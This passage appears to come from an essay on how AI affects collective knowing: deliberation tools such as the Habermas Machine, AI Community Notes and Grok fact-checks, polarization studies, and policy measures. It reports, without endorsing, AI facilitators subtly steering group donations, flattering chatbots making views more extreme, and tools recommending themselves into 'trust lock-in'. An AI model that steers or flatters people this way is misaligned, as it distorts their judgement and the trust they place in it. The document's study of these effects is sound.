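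A simple calculation shows why outside help matters so much. Let C be a community's ability to notice and repair its errors, from 0 to 1. Suppose that AI reduces C by 0.04 a year, and that the community's own efforts add

0.25 × C × (1 − C),

because repair requires both some remaining ability and something to repair. At C = 0.5 the community regains about 0.06 a year, more than it loses, and so it recovers. At C = 0.1 it regains only about 0.02 and keeps declining. The tipping point is 0.2. Now suppose that outsiders add another 0.05 × (1 − C) a year. The tipping point disappears, and even a community that starts at zero climbs back to about 0.85. A decline can therefore feed on itself for a while without becoming permanent.

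The numbers are invented, but they show that the pessimistic argument holds only if AI weakens the outsiders as well. AI could do that by giving everyone the same answers. If the physicists had relied on the same source as Lysenko's followers, they would have been less able to help. Marchal and colleagues describe a possible future in which people depend completely on AI in fields they can no longer understand, leaving no human experts to step in.

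Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which people keep trusting tools that don't deserve it because the tools go on recommending themselves. A competitor could break this cycle by exposing the tools' mistakes, as long as people still saw the competitor's evidence and had some way to judge it.

History is a biased guide to how often communities recover from their errors, because a community that never found its error would not know it had failed to recover.

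## Can AI improve collective knowing instead?

Communities recover from their errors when someone has the time and ability to find them, but few people do. A town may have only one reporter, and few towns could afford to hold a citizens' assembly (a group of randomly chosen residents who study an issue together) for every new bus line. The strongest case for AI is that with it, this work takes little time and money. AI can trace a claim to its source, sort 5,000 consultation letters or help residents talk through a disagreement, and most claims and disagreements now get no such attention.

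Supporters also say we should compare AI with the media people actually use. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time might mislead a careful reader of three newspapers, but it could be a great improvement for someone who relies on rumours. Enríquez and colleagues argue that societies have had to choose between meaningful deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many. They think AI could remove this trade-off because serving one more participant costs so little.

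### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks the winners. Members then rank these statements themselves, criticise the top-ranked one in private and receive revised versions.

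Members of 75 groups saw one statement from the machine and one from a human mediator, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler's team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in one of every five groups. It did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

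The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

The team then ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine cannot check facts, so if all five members of a group had been wrong about a bus line's running costs, it could have repeated their error in a clear statement that they supported.

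### Groups with a right answer

To test whether AI can help a group find the truth, researchers need a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that no one else saw. The group had ten ratings per candidate in total, but each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share what they knew.

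An LLM that did not know the correct answer followed each group's text chat as members chose a candidate. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. With the LLM, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it.

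A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may reflect greater agreement rather than better judgement. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without AI), which suggests they also reasoned from better information. Groups with private facilitators did just as well without clearly revealing more. In a real committee, members may also withhold facts because they want a particular outcome, and a polite reminder may not get them to share those facts.

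Automated help has already reached many more people than these experiments did. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that manages the queue of speakers and privately encourages quiet participants. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial that the paper reports, people randomly assigned to the platform changed their opinions roughly as much as people with a human moderator, online or in person. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

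Automation can therefore make deliberation cheaper without obviously changing its effect on opinion, though similar shifts in opinion don't show that people became better informed. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, say they have not managed to reproduce the friendships people form over coffee and shared meals. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues, in discussing the Habermas Machine, that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

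### Building agreement or manufacturing it

A tool that helps people agree can also influence what they agree on. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a town budget of $10 million, a 5.5-point shift would move $550,000.

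Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI had steered the outcome. The evidence of steering comes from an exploratory analysis of five-minute discussions and needs replication, but it shows why a group's satisfaction is poor evidence that the process was fair.

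Nobody had told these facilitators to favour particular charities. A dishonest operator could steer people on purpose, even with a mediator like the Habermas Machine, whose simulated election gives every member an equal vote. Residents can choose only among the statements that the first model drafts. If every draft supports the bus line and only the route differs, the winning statement will support the bus line, and the council can announce that residents have reached a consensus.

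Tessler's team found no sign that any slant in the statements explained the shifts in opinion, but they were trying to build a fair system. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that a mediator can also be unfair by accident. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and it would then misrepresent their votes.

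Some critics object to making agreement the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that even Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. That answers the objection only if the council reports the statement in full. A town could guard against abuse by publishing the opinions and the rejected drafts, and by letting opponents of the bus line run the same opinions through their own mediator.

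### Fact-checks on X

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) lets users propose short corrections to posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm fits this equation to the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 80% of raters lean left (a viewpoint of −1) and 20% lean right (+1), all raters are equally generous, and the average rating is 0.5. If everyone on the left rates a note at 1 and everyone on the right rates it at 0, its mean rating is 0.8. But in the equation, slant accounts for that entire pattern, so the note's helpfulness is 0. If everyone on both sides rates another note at 0.75, its mean is lower but its helpfulness is 0.25, so it ranks higher.

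In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write notes on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters when the analysis divided raters into three groups. The AI's notes did at least as well as human notes with each group on average, but did not appeal equally to both sides.

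X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap partly to timing, because X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, and late notes get fewer ratings. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

Raters thought the AI cited better sources and used more neutral language. But when they found fault with a note, they called it unnecessary 37% of the time for AI notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke, and 26% of the time for human notes. They called it incorrect about equally often (24% for AI notes and 23% for human notes). The AI's advantage seems to lie more in sourcing and tone than in accuracy, which the study did not measure independently.

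Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots were writing half of X's Community Notes. If those bots rely on similar models, they may miss the same errors. Human volunteers may also lose interest in writing notes that a bot can produce in seconds.

Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests on X for fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while human fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Reading the AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

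However, Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity. When readers knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response also depended on their party. A country where each party has its own trusted fact-checker could become more fragmented even if both fact-checkers were fairly accurate.

AI fact-checkers have particular trouble with breaking news because there is little reliable reporting for them to use. A DFRLab study found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran (described in Chopra, 2025, *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*). Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact journalists had already rated on a six-point scale. The models did poorly alone but better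 when researchers gave them selected evidence. Somebody has to gather that evidence, so AI fact-checking still depends on the reporters and fact-checkers it might replace.

### Do chatbots pull people away from extremes?

Some optimists think ordinary chatbots will moderate public opinion because their usual answers are closer to expert opinion than many social media posts are. The conversations in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories support this, although the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against those theories.

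Kaiping Chen and colleagues ran a less directed test, in which 3,290 people talked to GPT-3 about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement (*Scientific Reports*, 2024). People who doubted climate change enjoyed the conversation less than others did, but their attitudes moved further towards supporting action on it. The finding is encouraging because the chatbot changed minds without pleasing people. But GPT-3 is an old model, and training on users' ratings may have made later models less likely to contradict people.

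*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans talked politics with a chatbot. The conversations reduced polarization when they defied expectations, either because a chatbot representing the user's own side disagreed with her or because one representing the other side agreed. Polarization here includes how partisans feel about each other, so it can fall without anyone becoming better informed. Researchers also designed these conversations, whereas flattering chatbots have made people's political views more extreme.

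Moving towards the middle is also different from moving towards the truth. If half a town thinks smoking causes cancer and half thinks it doesn't, a compromise would leave the first half worse informed. Expert consensus is a better target, but it can be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria caused most of them. A chatbot trained on the medical literature of the time would probably have told people that Marshall and Warren were wrong. Chatbots that defend the consensus will usually improve people's beliefs, but the community still needs people like Marshall and Warren to test that consensus.

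### Earlier alarms about new media

Sceptics point out that people have often feared new media without good evidence. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and American publishers adopted a strict code that year. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier applied this scepticism to generative AI in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2023. They argued that more misinformation would make little difference because far more is already available than people consume, and a small minority reads most of it. Making fakes more realistic would also add little, they argued, since crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. They also doubted that personalization would make false messages much more persuasive.

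Evidence from the 2024 elections gave them some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half had no deceptive purpose. The makers of the rest could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in 2025 with *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay on AI and elections.

The usual reply is that a chatbot can answer each reader's doubts individually and at length, which newspapers and other earlier media could not do. The persuasion experiments partly support this. A conversation worked better than a short message, but personalization added very little, as Simon and colleagues would have expected.

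Their argument about demand is weaker for chatbots, because people ask chatbots questions and don't have to come across the content by chance. Their article was also about misinformation, so it gives little reason to dismiss the evidence that students learn less when AI does their exercises.

Some fears about earlier media were justified. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that radio slowed the growth of Nazi support in Germany while the Weimar government controlled the news, but increased support after Hitler came to power and took over the broadcasts. Past panics are a good reason to ask for evidence of a new danger, but they don't show that the danger is absent.

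### Why early choices might matter

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that AI could make people's reasoning much better or much worse. The "good" is tools that check claims, make forecasts or show how often a speaker has been right. The "bad" is harm that nobody intends, such as a flood of plausible errors or people trusting poor tools. The "ugly" is deliberate abuse, including propaganda and surveillance that makes people afraid to think freely.

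The essay argues that early choices matter because each direction tends to reinforce itself, partly through the text later models train on. Users also learn from early chatbots what to expect, which shapes the market for later ones. A company that leaves out sources will lose customers if people are used to seeing them, but an honest chatbot may seem rude to people who are used to praise.

In the past, such trends were limited because distorting public knowledge took many willing helpers and because people had time to learn the new tricks. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both limits by replacing the helpers and by changing things faster than people can adapt. It also expects a limit to how bad things can get, since people are not infinitely suggestible and can compare what they hear with information from other countries. But that limit may weaken if AI systems filter what people see of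 the outside world.

The argument is plausible, but it is based on judgement rather than measurement. Forethought says that much better or much worse reasoning is "decently likely" but gives no probability. AI can also speed up adaptation, as when one system detects another's fakes. An early lead may not last, either. Most people abandoned the first popular search engines once Google offered better results. The case for acting early is stronger when a choice would be hard to reverse, such as when a school system stops teaching pupils to check sources, than when users can quickly switch to a better product.

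### Measures beyond a single chatbot

Tutors that give hints and training against sycophancy can improve one chatbot, but they leave alone the effects that appear only when many people use AI. Governments, platforms and researchers have proposed broader measures:

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | How far it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitoring of users | All three mechanisms, by detecting harm | Separate experiments |
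| Usage data for researchers | Sycophancy and feedback loops | Required of large platforms in the EU; mostly voluntary for chatbots |
| Provenance records | Feedback loops and fake evidence | In use, but patchy |
| Funding for human-made knowledge | The loss of shared knowledge through offloading | Tried for news |
| Rules on manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | In force in the EU since February 2025 |

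Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. That would catch false answers but not a decline in users' judgement. Researchers could detect such a decline only by following people for years, preferably with some randomly assigned to use AI less. Britain's AI Security Institute took part in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, so public bodies can do such work, but no permanent programme of this kind seems to exist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend simulating the risks to institutions before they occur. A simulation would be quicker than a study lasting years, but its results would depend on how realistically the simulated people behaved.

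Researchers also need to see how people use AI in private. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbots do not automatically count as platforms or search engines, so much of their use may fall outside these rules.

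Access that companies voluntarily give researchers has produced useful evidence, some of it reassuring. Meta worked with outside academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. Showing people posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm changed what they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization over three months. Meta controlled the data, and the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Li and Bakker could study Community Notes ratings without permission because X publishes them.

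Provenance records show where content came from and how people have edited it. Marchal and colleagues want these records for AI-generated content, and Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes a future in which readers can look up the origin of any claim they see. A resident could then tell that three posts about passenger numbers all came from one chatbot and count them as one piece of evidence.

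Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance labels on 595 people in the US and UK in 2023. The labels made people trust deceptive images and videos less, but incomplete records sometimes made them doubt honest ones. The labels also depend on platforms keeping the records. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms in 2025, only one told viewers that it was not real. Text is harder to label because anyone can copy a chatbot's words without the record.

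Funding would help only if it reached people who produce knowledge that AI can't. Australia passed a law in 2021 to make large platforms bargain with news publishers, and a government review counted more than 30 deals the next year. But Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals, and when Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. These cases show that governments can get money to publishers for a while, but not that the money paid for more reporting. AI companies have also paid some publishers for their articles, but these deals do little for the volunteers who write for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow. Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience, but the idea still needs to be tested.

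The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no published case seems to have tested either ban.

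A chatbot that talked a lonely pensioner out of her savings might well break these rules, but one that made an accurate, one-sided case for the bus line almost certainly would not. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models goes further by asking developers to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation" before release. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still think existing rules offer only limited tools for harms that build up across a society, such as many institutions depending on the same model. A ban on manipulation also doesn't address offloading, because a chatbot that does a pupil's homework at his request has not manipulated him.
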